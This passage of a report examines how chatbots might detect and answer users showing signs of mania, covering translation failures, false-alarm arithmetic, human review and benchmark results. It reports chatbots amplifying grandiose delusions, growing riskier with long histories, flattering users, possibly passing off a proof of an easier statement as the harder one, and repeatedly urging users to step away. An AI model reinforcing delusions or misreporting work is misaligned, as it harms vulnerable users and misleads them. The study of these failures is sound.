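Language is a further problem. In *Lost without translation*, Shivaprakash, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) collected 247 phrases, in 11 languages including English, that people in India might use to describe their mood. Each phrase described depression, a normal mood, euphoric mania or dysphoric mania, in which the person is agitated or unhappy rather than elated. Mental health professionals supplied most of them as examples of what patients say.

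The researchers used models that turn text into numbers representing its meaning, then had software sort the results into four groups. If the models had captured mood, the groups should have matched the four states. Phrases in their original scripts scored 0.002 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is roughly what chance would produce. The software put 31% of them in the right group, when calling every phrase "depression" would have been right 30% of the time. One phrase it got wrong was Bengali for "I am feeling exuberant."

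Accuracy rose sharply, to 80%, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro translated the phrases into English, almost matching the 81% with translations by bilingual psychiatrists. Translating the psychiatrists' English into Chinese, for a model trained extensively in Chinese, raised accuracy to 84%.

The failure lay mainly with the smaller models that converted the original text into numbers. The result is less discouraging for chatbots, because Gemini must have understood most of the phrases to translate them so well. But a company that used one of the smaller models to scan messages cheaply could miss mania in Bengali or Kannada even if its chatbot handled both languages well. The phrases were direct answers to a question about mood, and Shivaprakash and colleagues point out that the cues in a real clinical conversation are often only implied.

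A chatbot may also misread someone writing in a second language. Their sentences may be short, blunt or oddly joined because of their vocabulary rather than their state of mind, and a common boast or blessing can sound grandiose when translated literally into English. Comparing a message with the person's earlier ones also helps here, if they wrote those in the same language.

Even a good translation doesn't remove differences in how people understand the symptoms. In one study that Dines and colleagues cite, 5,606 people in five regions, from Central Europe to the Far East, completed a hypomania checklist. Most of the questions worked in much the same way everywhere, but the three on coffee, flight of ideas and a reduced need for sleep did not.

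## What false alarms would cost, and who would bear them

Even if a company built a detector of mania that was more accurate than the questionnaires doctors use, most of its flags could still be wrong, because very few chatbot users are manic in any given week. How much this matters depends on what the chatbot does next. A healthy person can answer a needless question about sleep in a few seconds, but a mistaken message to their mother could start a long family argument.

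### How common the signs are

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It gave no separate figure for mania. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million but didn't revise the percentage. If the October rate still held, about 630,000 people a week would show such signs.

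OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% depends on imperfect detection. A detector with a specificity of 99.9% would wrongly flag 0.1% of healthy users, which is more than the entire estimate. Either OpenAI's software is more specific than that or the company corrected for false positives, but it doesn't say which. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

OpenAI describes the difficulty as a trade-off between precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity). It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI thinks the same share of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

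### How often a flag would be right

If everyone in OpenAI's 0.07% were manic, which is a generous assumption, a million users would include 700 people with mania and 999,300 without. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would catch 630 of the 700 but also flag 9,993 of the others. Only about 6% of the people it flagged would be manic.

The table repeats the calculation under other assumptions. The third row uses the accuracy of the Mood Disorder Questionnaire in the Italian general population. The comparison is rough, because that questionnaire doesn't test for current mania. The last two rows use a guess that 5% of users who have disclosed bipolar disorder are manic at the time.

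| Users | Sensitivity and specificity | Correct flags per million | False flags per million | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 90%, 99% | 630 | 9,993 | 6% |
| Everyone | 90%, 99.9% | 630 | 999 | 39% |
| Everyone | 43%, 96% | 301 | 39,972 | 0.7% |
| Disclosed bipolar disorder | 90%, 99% | 45,000 | 9,500 | 83% |
| Disclosed bipolar disorder | 90%, 95% | 45,000 | 47,500 | 49% |

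Specificity matters far more than sensitivity when a condition is this rare. If the first detector caught every manic user, it would add only 70 correct flags, and more than nine in ten of its flags would still be wrong. Cutting its false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise the share of correct flags from 6% to 39%.

The last row allows for the possibility that people who have disclosed bipolar disorder may be harder to classify. They write about lithium, past episodes and fear of relapse while they are well, and a detector could mistake any of this for illness. If its specificity fell to 95%, about half of its flags in this group would be wrong. That is still a much smaller share than among users in general, which is a reason besides consent to concentrate monitoring on people who ask for it.

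A flagged user is about 85 times as likely to be manic as users in general (6% versus 0.07%). That may be reason enough to find out more, but it isn't enough to treat the user as ill.

### How much error each response can tolerate

With the first detector, about 16 healthy people would receive the chatbot's response for every manic person who did. The response is therefore worthwhile only if it helps the manic person more than it harms the 16 healthy people combined.

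Suppose a question about sleep does a manic user 20 units of good on average, and annoys a healthy user enough to count as one unit of harm. The chatbot should ask if at least about 5% of flags (1 in 21) are right. Now suppose a message to a relative does a manic user 100 units of good, but does a healthy user 50 units of harm through embarrassment and lost trust. The company should send it only if at least a third of flags are right. A detector whose accuracy falls between these two thresholds would justify the question but not the message.

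The units are arbitrary, but the conclusion holds whenever a stronger response increases the harm to healthy people by a larger factor than it increases the benefit to manic people. That seems likely for alerts, which the company can't take back, and for refusing help, since a healthy person loses the service while a determined manic person can often get it elsewhere.

Asking flagged users a question can also improve the detector's accuracy. Suppose the chatbot asks all 10,623 of them whether they feel fully rested after so little sleep, and 80% of those with mania say yes but only 10% of the others do. Keeping only those who say yes leaves 504 people with mania and 999 without, so the chance that a flagged user is manic rises from 6% to about 34%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because some users would ignore the question, and the people most likely to be flagged wrongly may be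 those who thrive on little sleep and would also say yes.

A company might prefer responses that users never notice, such as making the chatbot less effusive or passing the conversation to a more cautious model. Each mistake would then do a healthy user very little harm. But users couldn't report mistakes they didn't notice, so the company would have trouble finding out how often it was wrong.

Raising the threshold for an alert reduces false alarms but misses more people who need help. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covered a report that found OpenAI's system had failed to send parents alerts. Those alerts concern suicide, not mania, but an alert for mania would have to work from less explicit messages, so it shouldn't be assumed that false alarms would be the only problem.

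### Who would be wrongly flagged

Most false flags would probably fall on people whose ordinary lives resemble a manic episode, such as night workers, new parents and founders before a launch, and some of them might have to explain themselves repeatedly. If a detector with 99% specificity checked everyone once a week and made its errors at random, about 41% of healthy users would be falsely flagged at least once in a year. If it wrongly flagged the same people every week, only 1% would be affected, but each of them would receive 52 false flags. Real errors would fall between these extremes, probably closer to the second, because people who work nights one week usually work nights the next. A company could hide this concentration by reporting only its average error rate.

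The cost of a single error also varies from person to person:

- **Someone with bipolar disorder who is well.** A false flag could turn a good week into a suspected relapse. If relatives received it, they might press her to take more medication or stop listening to her.
- **A pilot.** US aviation rules disqualify people with bipolar disorder from holding a medical certificate unless the regulator makes an exception, so a pilot has good reason to fear even a mistaken record.
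- **A parent in a custody dispute.** The other parent's lawyer could try to obtain a stored flag and present it as evidence of instability.
- **A student with a new theory.** A remark about their health could discourage them from asking for the criticism that would improve the theory.

The lasting harm of a wrong flag is hard to quantify. In the interviews described earlier, Inder and colleagues found self-doubt among people with bipolar disorder, but those people actually had the illness and had lived with it. A passing remark from software has much less authority than a psychiatrist's diagnosis, and many users would dismiss it. Others might take it seriously because they already trust the chatbot enough to ask it about their health.

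Wrong referrals would also affect people who had never used a chatbot. Suppose a company with 900 million weekly users ran the first detector and suggested a doctor to everyone it flagged. In the first week, about nine million people would receive that suggestion needlessly. If only one in 100 of them made an appointment, doctors would have about 90,000 extra appointments. Where waiting lists are long, some of these would delay care for people who were ill.

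Some of those appointments would still be useful. As in the American survey that Cantone and colleagues cite, many of the people wrongly flagged might have another problem, such as anxiety or depression, that a doctor could help with. This is one reason to suggest help without naming an illness. A doctor who hears "ChatGPT thinks I'm manic" may start with the wrong explanation instead of considering several, as they would on hearing "I've hardly slept for a week."

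### What it takes for people to check

Companies could reduce false alarms by having people review flags before anyone acts on them. OpenAI already does this for some kinds of danger. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times, reports that in early 2025 the company's investigations team looked for fraud, influence operations and child exploitation but not yet for psychological distress. Adler told Fortune that the human safety nets seemed not to have worked in Allan Brooks's case that May.

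A small team trained on OpenAI's usage policies reads conversations flagged for threats against other people and can ban accounts, Al-Sibai reported for Futurism. If the reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm, OpenAI may refer the case to the police. Many users were angry when OpenAI announced this. The policy isn't about mania, but it could affect someone who writes something threatening while manic and irritable. A reviewer who assesses only the threat might then send the police to someone who needs a doctor.

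Trusted Contact, OpenAI's opt-in alert for self-harm, is a closer model. OpenAI cautions that, even with human review, a notification "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing". The company can accept that uncertainty partly because the user chose the contact, and partly because a mistaken alert about suicide usually leads to nothing worse than an awkward phone call. If an alert about mania were unrequested, the user would not have chosen the contact, and the call might turn into an argument about whether the user was ill.

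Checking flags for mania across all of ChatGPT would require a far larger review team than OpenAI has now. Even with a specificity of 99.9%, a detector would produce about 1.5 million flags a week among 900 million users. At ten minutes per flag, checking them would take about 7,000 full-time reviewers. With a specificity of 99%, it would take more than 45,000. Ten minutes is probably too short, because mania often shows as a change over days.

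Those reviewers would spend much of their time reading healthy people's private conversations. With the first detector, they would read about 16 healthy users' chats for every manic user's. One former worker told the Pulitzer Center's reporter that the job used to feel like reading people's diaries for a living. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that workers already read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contained sensitive personal information. A user may reasonably accept one stranger reading their messages to prevent a suicide but object to thousands reading them to look for unusual excitement.

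Reviewers would make mistakes too, since even Chen and colleagues' two psychologists often disagreed about what they read. Suppose reviewers kept 90% of the correct flags and rejected 90% of the false ones. With the first detector, 567 correct flags and 999 false ones would remain per million users, so nearly two thirds of the alerts would still be wrong. That share could be higher in practice, because reviewers would see the same text as the software and could easily make the same mistakes.

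Asking the user would take less work than having someone else check, and nobody else would have to read their messages. The user knows whether they have a new baby or a deadline that could explain the signs. But a manic user may give a reassuring answer and believe it, so asking works well for removing false alarms, though it can't reliably confirm that someone is well.

### When the discovery is real

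A user who says they have solved a famous problem with a chatbot's help sounds grandiose. A few years ago, such a claim was almost always false, but a chatbot can no longer safely assume that it is.

In April 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, got ChatGPT to prove a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed about 60 years earlier. The conjecture concerned sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that the proof came from a single prompt on an idle Monday afternoon, and that Price didn't know the problem's history. The model used a formula well known in related fields, but nobody had thought to apply it to this problem.

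Three months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable to refute the Jacobian conjecture, a much more famous problem from 1939. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map can be undone near any given point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the original across the whole space.

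Alpöge's map in three variables has a determinant of −2 everywhere, yet it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the result doesn't determine the starting point. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, calls checking this "an extremely quick verification" and shows that the conjecture also fails in every higher dimension. It remains open in two dimensions.

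Alpöge made the announcement in a casual post on X, which Monash Lens quotes in its headline, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Software that assessed the wording and ignored the mathematics could easily classify an offhand message about overturning a famous conjecture as grandiosity.

A chatbot may mistake a true claim for a delusion if the claim rests on a discovery made after the chatbot's training ended. Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, describes asking Claude what mathematicians had believed before a counterexample was found. Claude replied that nobody had found one, although Alpöge had announced his a couple of days earlier. It then asked for a source, which was a sensible response to a surprising claim. If it had treated the claim as a sign of illness, it would have questioned the health of someone who was better informed than it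 was.

Checking the work avoids this mistake, because the answer doesn't depend on who did it or how excited they are. A counterexample is often the easiest result to check. A chatbot that can run code could calculate the determinant and test the points in seconds. *One Tiny Map* (Aragon, 2026) includes an anecdote about another AI that did this after first rejecting the result. A proof usually takes more work to check. Jared Duker Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician who had tried to solve Price's problem himself, said ChatGPT's raw proof was "actually quite poor" and needed an expert to work out what it meant. A muddled proof from an amateur can therefore contain a correct idea.

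Proof assistants, programs that accept a proof only if every step follows from the ones before, offer a more independent check than the chatbot's own opinion. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz used one called Isabelle to verify Alpöge's map the day it was announced (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). Someone still has to confirm that the statement in the program is the one the user claims to have proved. A flattering chatbot could formalise an easier statement, get a proof of it accepted, and congratulate the user on proving the harder one.

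The same approach could have helped Allan Brooks. He could have tested the claim that his mathematics broke encryption by trying to read a message encrypted with a key he didn't have. A failed test might have shaken his belief on the first day, or it might have done nothing, since contrary evidence doesn't shift a grandiose delusion. A user who explains away one clear failure after another is more worrying than one who only makes the original claim, though plenty of healthy people also defend their theories for too long.

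Whether a person's proof is correct is weak evidence of whether they are manic. Most people who produce a wrong proof are well, and a person can produce a correct one during a manic episode. Price's idle afternoon looks nothing like mania and Brooks's marathon sessions might, but that is because of how they lived, not whether they were right. If a user has a valid counterexample, has slept six hours since Monday and is selling their flat to found an institute, the chatbot can confirm the mathematics and still express concern about the sleep and the flat.

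## Which replies do good?

When a chatbot brings up someone's sleep or spending, what it writes matters a lot. Clinicians have long experience talking to people who are manic or grandiose, and researchers have scored thousands of chatbot replies to simulated users. Neither source yet shows how a given reply affects a real person with mania.

### What clinicians advise

Clinicians generally advise staying calm, neither arguing nor agreeing, attending to sleep and safety, delaying major decisions, and involving people the person trusts. The evidence for this advice is uneven, and most of it comes from face-to-face care.

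The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends calm surroundings and less stimulation for people with mania or hypomania. This advice rests mainly on clinical experience. In a chat, the equivalent would be short, plain replies that add no new ideas, because long lists and offers of further help give a distractible reader more to think about.

The advice to neither argue nor agree comes from work on psychosis. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) calls this "non-collusive empathy", which means acknowledging what the person feels without endorsing the belief behind it. The paper cites interviews and observations in acute care, where psychiatrists asked what a patient believed and how it affected them, but questioned the belief only cautiously. A blunt challenge can make a patient defensive and damage the relationship.

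This approach probably suits grandiose delusions in mania too, but acknowledging the feeling is harder because telling an elated person "that sounds thrilling" may intensify the elation, while "that sounds frightening" does little to intensify a terrified person's fear. "You have a lot of energy tonight" is safer. The approach also offers little guidance when a manic person has no false belief but wants to quit their job.

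Some direct evidence on sleep comes from a small Norwegian trial (Henriksen and colleagues, 2016), in which patients in hospital with mania wore either orange glasses that blocked blue light or clear ones from early evening until morning. After a week, mania scores had fallen by about 14 points with the orange glasses and by less than 2 with the clear ones. Only 23 patients completed the trial, and they were also receiving ordinary treatment. Still, the result suggests that a dark, quiet night may help, which is a reason for a chatbot to end a conversation at 3 a.m. For safety, a chatbot should also ask about drugs, driving and thoughts of suicide, which can occur during agitated mania.

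NICE recommends that clinicians advise people with mania not to make important decisions until they have recovered. Some cognitive therapists teach people to wait 48 hours before acting on a big idea and to ask two trusted people about it first. They teach these rules as part of longer courses, so nobody knows how much the rules help on their own.

A Spanish trial (Reinares and colleagues, 2008) offers indirect support for involving trusted people. Among 113 patients with bipolar disorder, those whose carers attended 12 group sessions about the illness had fewer relapses into mania or hypomania over the next year than those whose carers did not. But the patients were well and on medication when the trial began, and the carers who attended had learned what to do, whereas a relative who gets an unexpected call may not know.

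### How chatbots reply to simulated users

Most tests of chatbots use a simulated user, either a fixed script or a second language model playing a part. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* describes SIM-VAIL, whose simulated users included some with mania. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025), *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) and Aquilina and colleagues tested replies to delusions. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* used a script about emerging psychosis. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) covered other crises.

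| Test | Chatbots | Conversations | What the users had |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIM-VAIL | 9, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 | 810, of up to 10 turns | Mania, psychosis, depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment |
| Au Yeung and colleagues | 8, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 128, each with 12 scripted messages | Delusions, some of them grandiose |
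| Nicholls and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast | 200 single replies, after 0, 50 or 116 earlier turns | A delusion with growing grandiosity |
| Aquilina and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and four open models | 4,200, of 16 turns | Distress, with or without delusions |
| *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* | 15, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek | One 30-message script for each | Emerging psychosis |
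| Vowels and colleagues | 33, from 14 providers | 200 cases, of up to 20 turns | Suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse or no risk |

#### Mania and money

In SIM-VAIL, a language model played users who each had one of the five conditions and one of six aims, such as getting help with a risky plan or playing down symptoms. The manic users were confident, impulsive and in a hurry, and felt little need for sleep. Another model rated how concerning each reply was, from 1 to 10. Ratings were highest for replies to users with psychosis or mania, and also rose fastest in those conversations. Healthy simulated users with the same six aims received less concerning replies, so the aims alone don't explain the higher ratings.

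Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an average score close to 1, followed by GPT-5 at about 3. Grok 4 did worst. Claude models had also played the users and rated the replies, so the researchers repeated Claude Sonnet 4.5's test with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose from 1.0 to 1.9, which was still lower than any other chatbot's score in the main test. The researchers had instructed the simulated users to draw out unsafe replies, so ordinary conversations would probably go better.

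Au Yeung and colleagues rated replies to delusions from 0 (challenging the belief) to 2 (amplifying it). The average was 1.13 for grandiose and messianic delusions, compared with 0.74 for romantic ones and 0.66 for the belief that ordinary events carry personal messages. Chatbots did worse when users made indirect, plausible-sounding requests than when they stated their beliefs and intentions openly. They were also less likely to suggest help when the danger was financial ruin or isolation than when it was self-harm. That is a serious weakness in cases of mania, where a ruinous request often looks like ordinary business. The test used models from 2025 or earlier, and later ones have generally improved.

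#### What a long history does

Nicholls and colleagues wrote messages from a fictional user, "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation he can edit. He grows more grandiose, though he isn't manic. An early version of GPT-5 replied to his messages and helped build the delusion. The researchers then gave five models none, some or all of that history, followed by a new message from Lee, and people rated the replies on scales from 0 to 3.

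With more conversation history, GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 to 2.12. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 became safer, because they used what Lee had written as evidence that he was unwell. GPT-5.2's replies were weakest without any history. When Lee announced his special status in a first message, it treated the claim as a metaphor and offered to help him write a "creative manifesto". After 50 turns of history, it urged him to see a professional. A chatbot may therefore be least cautious with a grandiose user it has no history with.

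Flattery was surprisingly rare, even in some of the most harmful replies, which did damage by treating the delusion as true. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, urged Lee to stay on his mood stabilisers to protect his ability to record glitches in the simulation. The advice was right, but the reason strengthened the delusion. A chatbot could make the same mistake with a manic user by writing, "A mind like yours needs rest before it changes the world."

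Claude Opus 4.5 usually stopped the conversation, admitted that its earlier replies had helped build Lee's beliefs, and directed him to other people. Nicholls and colleagues think the admission makes a change of direction feel less like betrayal, but they judged this from transcripts, and nobody has tested it on people in this state. If they are right, Anthropic's instruction described above, that Claude should not go back over its earlier behaviour, may do harm in long conversations.

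#### Distress is the wrong signal

Aquilina and colleagues simulated each user twice, once with a delusion and once with similar distress but no delusion. When users began to mention harming themselves or others, the open model OLMo suggested help at least once in 66% of the conversations without a delusion but only 22% of those with one. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no such gap. They also endorsed a delusion in fewer than 5% of replies, compared with 41 to 61% for the four open models.

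The researchers then tried to improve the open models. Having a model assess the user's distress before replying didn't make it endorse delusions less, and distress is a poor signal of mania too, as the Iceland example showed. Models did endorse delusions less when they looked for them and then planned a reply, but they were unreliable at spotting them. One flagged delusions in 62% of messages from distressed users who had none, and another missed 80% of real delusions.

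#### When to speak, and what to ask

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* tested 15 models on the same 30 messages, each representing one day, from a stressed, isolated man who was losing sleep and slowly becoming psychotic. On day 3, Claude Haiku 4.5 began to treat his experiences as possible symptoms and advised him to step away from the chatbot. It gave this advice on 28 of the 30 days. GPT-5.1 Instant raised the possibility of illness on day 7 but never suggested that he use it less. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Gemini 2.5 models never settled on the view that he was unwell.

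The researchers describe Claude Haiku 4.5's response as premature, but the man did become psychotic, so in hindsight Haiku was the first model to be right. The test had no second script about a man who was merely tired and stressed, so we can't tell whether Haiku recognized warning signs or would have responded the same way to almost anyone. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the same view on day 5 and gave much more emotional support along with its advice to step away, though the raters often disagreed about how supportive a reply was.

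K-Bench found that chatbots were weaker at exploring a risk with further questions than at clinical judgement, although it didn't test mania or delusions. Across 125 combinations of model and settings, the average score out of 100 was 99.8 for clinical judgement and 79.9 for exploring risk, where the lowest score was 22.1. A chatbot needs to ask such questions to distinguish mania from the effects of a newborn baby or a deadline. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, at almost 99, and Claude Fable 5 had the highest score on the risk measures, at 96.

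All six tests measure what chatbots write, not what happens to users. A scripted user sends the same messages regardless of the chatbot's replies, and a simulated user's reactions are a language model's predictions. Aquilina and colleagues state that their scores are not clinical outcomes. A manic person could receive a reply with a perfect score and still go ahead with a risky financial decision.

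### What the companies report

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its updated GPT-5 gave acceptable replies 92% of the time in an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, compared with 27% for the version released in August. The test combined mania with psychosis and isolated delusions, so there is no separate score for mania. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the test around cases its models were handling badly. The August score was therefore likely to be low, and the increase is weak evidence of how much ordinary conversations improved.

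Clinicians found a smaller improvement. They judged that the updated model gave 39% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o, whereas the automated scores imply about 90% fewer failures than the August model. The two comparisons used different older models, so both figures can be right. The clinicians often disagreed with each other, which makes their figure less certain.

OpenAI published one of the improved replies, which responds to a terrified user who believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model replies that no aircraft can do this, suggests slow breathing and naming nearby objects, and recommends talking to a professional or a friend. The denial is blunter than the cautious questioning psychiatrists use. The exercises suit someone in a panic, but would make little sense to someone who feels better than ever.

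Anthropic reported that its three Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 for encouraging users' delusions. One Claude model played the user, another graded the conversation, and people did some checks. Anthropic published only relative scores, which don't show how often any model encouraged a delusion.

Claude Opus 4.5 did very well with Lee but rarely corrected course in Anthropic's earlier test with older conversations. This is probably because Lee was obviously ill, while Anthropic used a broad set of conversations without selecting the worst ones. The model may change course when the user is plainly delusional but continue in the same tone when the problem is ordinary flattery. The early days of a manic episode probably look more like ordinary flattery.

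Newer models are better in some respects, as Transluce found for obvious crises. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every safety evaluation. The card also reports large gains in conversations where danger becomes clear only gradually, though these conversations were about self-harm and violence.

Progress hasn't been steady, however. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz saw no improvement in that model's mental health results and pointed out that OpenAI's measure only checks whether a reply breaks OpenAI's policies. Anthropic reported mixed results for Claude Mythos 5.1 compared with Mythos 5 on a group of tests that included user wellbeing. OpenAI cautions against comparing scores from different system cards because it changes its tests and graders over time, so the 92% from 2025 can't serve as a baseline for a model released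 in late 2026.

### From a quieter tone to a phone call

A chatbot that detects possible signs of mania can respond in several ways, from changing its tone to contacting another person. It can combine these responses, and the evidence for each is different.

**Stopping reinforcement** is the least intrusive response. In one SIM-VAIL experiment, researchers took conversations that had gone wrong, replaced the first seriously concerning reply in each with a calmer one, and let the conversations continue. The chatbot's next five replies were about 0.4 points less concerning on the ten-point scale. The effect was small but lasting, though the result combines all five conditions. A healthy user loses little beyond some encouragement. The main danger is a sudden change of tone, since someone who has heard for two weeks that their idea is brilliant may take coolness as rejection or sabotage.

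**Asking about sleep** also has little downside, and the answer can change what the chatbot should do next. "Are you tired?" is a more useful question than "How long did you sleep?" because it helps distinguish mania from insomnia. No trial has tested whether asking leads anyone to go to bed. Complaints about Claude's bedtime advice suggest that users will learn to ignore the question if the chatbot asks it every night.

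**Voicing concern** gives the user information they may not have, and could work while they still have some insight into their condition. Clinical advice favours describing what the person has written over naming an illness. But a manic user may still become irritated and leave, and a healthy one may feel insulted. The chatbot can limit both risks by raising the concern clearly once, and again only if something changes. Users would be very unlikely to tolerate a month of Claude Haiku 4.5's near-daily advice to step away.

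NICE's advice and the 48-hour rule both support **suggesting a pause** before an irreversible step. The chatbot doesn't have to judge whether the user is ill, because waiting two days before emptying a savings account is sensible for most people. The risk of waiting depends on the deadline. Delaying a resignation until Monday usually does no harm, but delaying a bid for a house may mean losing it. A chatbot should therefore ask whether anything really has to happen tonight, since urgency is often part of mania.

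**Declining to help** has a more obvious downside, and its benefit depends on how hard the task is to do elsewhere. Anyone can write a two-line resignation letter, so refusing to draft one mostly signals an objection. If the chatbot has access to the user's bank account, refusing to make a transfer could delay it long enough to matter. A flat refusal may also end the conversation before the chatbot can suggest something better. GPT-5.2 avoided a flat refusal in the test with Lee, who wanted a letter telling his family about the simulation. It declined to write that letter but drafted another that described his frightening thoughts and asked for their support. Nobody knows whether a real person in his position would have sent it.

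**Suggesting care** leaves the user freer than a refusal does, but it implies more strongly that they are ill. In all the tests of delusions, it counted as a mark of a good reply. It could also do more good than any other reply, since the relapse-prevention trials combined early recognition with prompt treatment. But a referral helps only if the person goes and someone sees them in time. "Please seek professional help" is easy to skip at the end of a long message. A reply is more likely to be useful if it suggests something specific, such as a same-day appointment or a 24-hour crisis line, and gives a plain reason that the person can repeat to a doctor.

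**Alerting another person** is the only response that could help someone who ignores everything the chatbot writes, but it is also the hardest to undo. The Spanish trial suggests that informed carers can reduce manic relapses, but none of the chatbot tests examined alerts. OpenAI's Trusted Contact covers only self-harm. If the chatbot instead helps the user contact someone, it avoids most of the harms of a mistaken alert.

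### Three days awake

Suppose a man writes to a chatbot at 4 a.m. on a Friday. He hasn't slept since Tuesday, feels superb and has invented a filter that makes seawater drinkable for almost nothing. He wants a resignation letter to send before his manager wakes up, and instructions for investing his £60,000 savings in a company that will manufacture the filter.

A user who says he hasn't slept for three days could be manic, may have taken a stimulant, or could be exaggerating after three bad nights. The chatbot doesn't need to identify the cause before it responds, because three days without sleep is dangerous whatever the cause. Even healthy people can begin to hallucinate after that long, and he shouldn't drive. The chatbot is therefore justified in suggesting that he get medical help that day, without mentioning mania.

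The chatbot could reply: "Three days without sleep needs a doctor's attention today, even if you feel great. Please don't drive. I'd leave the letter and the money until you've slept and someone you trust has looked at the plan. If the filter works, it will still work next week. Do you feel tired at all, and have you taken anything to stay awake?"

This reply is short, gives him one clear reason to see a doctor and asks two questions whose answers matter. The phrase "if the filter works" neither endorses the invention nor dismisses it. "Your filter is too important to launch while you're exhausted" would also recommend a delay, but it would confirm that the filter is important. A reply that looks more cautious, such as "You are having a manic episode and I can't continue this conversation", could also fail because it claims more than the chatbot can know and leaves him alone with his plan.

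If the same chatbot had been praising the filter since midnight, it should admit that too: "I was too enthusiastic earlier. I haven't seen any evidence that it works." Otherwise he may decide that the earlier praise was the honest answer.

The chatbot could decline to write the resignation and offer an email asking for a few days off instead. He would get the free time he wants and keep his job. The chatbot can also explain that if he moves his savings into a company account he controls, he can usually move them back, but if he pays a manufacturer for 10,000 filters, he probably can't recover the money. It can then suggest a cheap first step, such as having a laboratory test a single filter.

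Suggesting a pause can be worthwhile even if it rarely works. Suppose there is a 30% chance that he is manic and would otherwise lose all £60,000, and that the suggestion prevents the loss in one such case in ten. It then saves £1,800 on average (0.3 × 0.1 × £60,000). If he is well, waiting a week might cost him a few hundred pounds. These figures are rough guesses, but even if the chance of mania were only 10%, the suggestion would save £600 on average and still be worthwhile.

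The chatbot's next step should depend on his answers. If he writes that he feels terrible, has been awake with a sick child and has been planning for a year to resign, mania becomes much less likely. The chatbot can then treat the investment as an ordinary risky decision and help with the letter once he has slept. If he replies that he no longer needs sleep and that his wife is trying to hold him back, there is much more reason for concern. The chatbot should then keep declining to help with the payment, recommend urgent care that morning, and ask whether his wife is at home. If he mentions suicide, threatens someone or becomes confused, it should direct him to emergency services.

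He may also reply that another chatbot will write the letter, and he may be right. Repeating the warning in every message would probably only make him leave sooner. The chatbot could stay available and suggest one small task he might accept, such as texting his brother: "I haven't slept since Tuesday. Can you come over this morning?"
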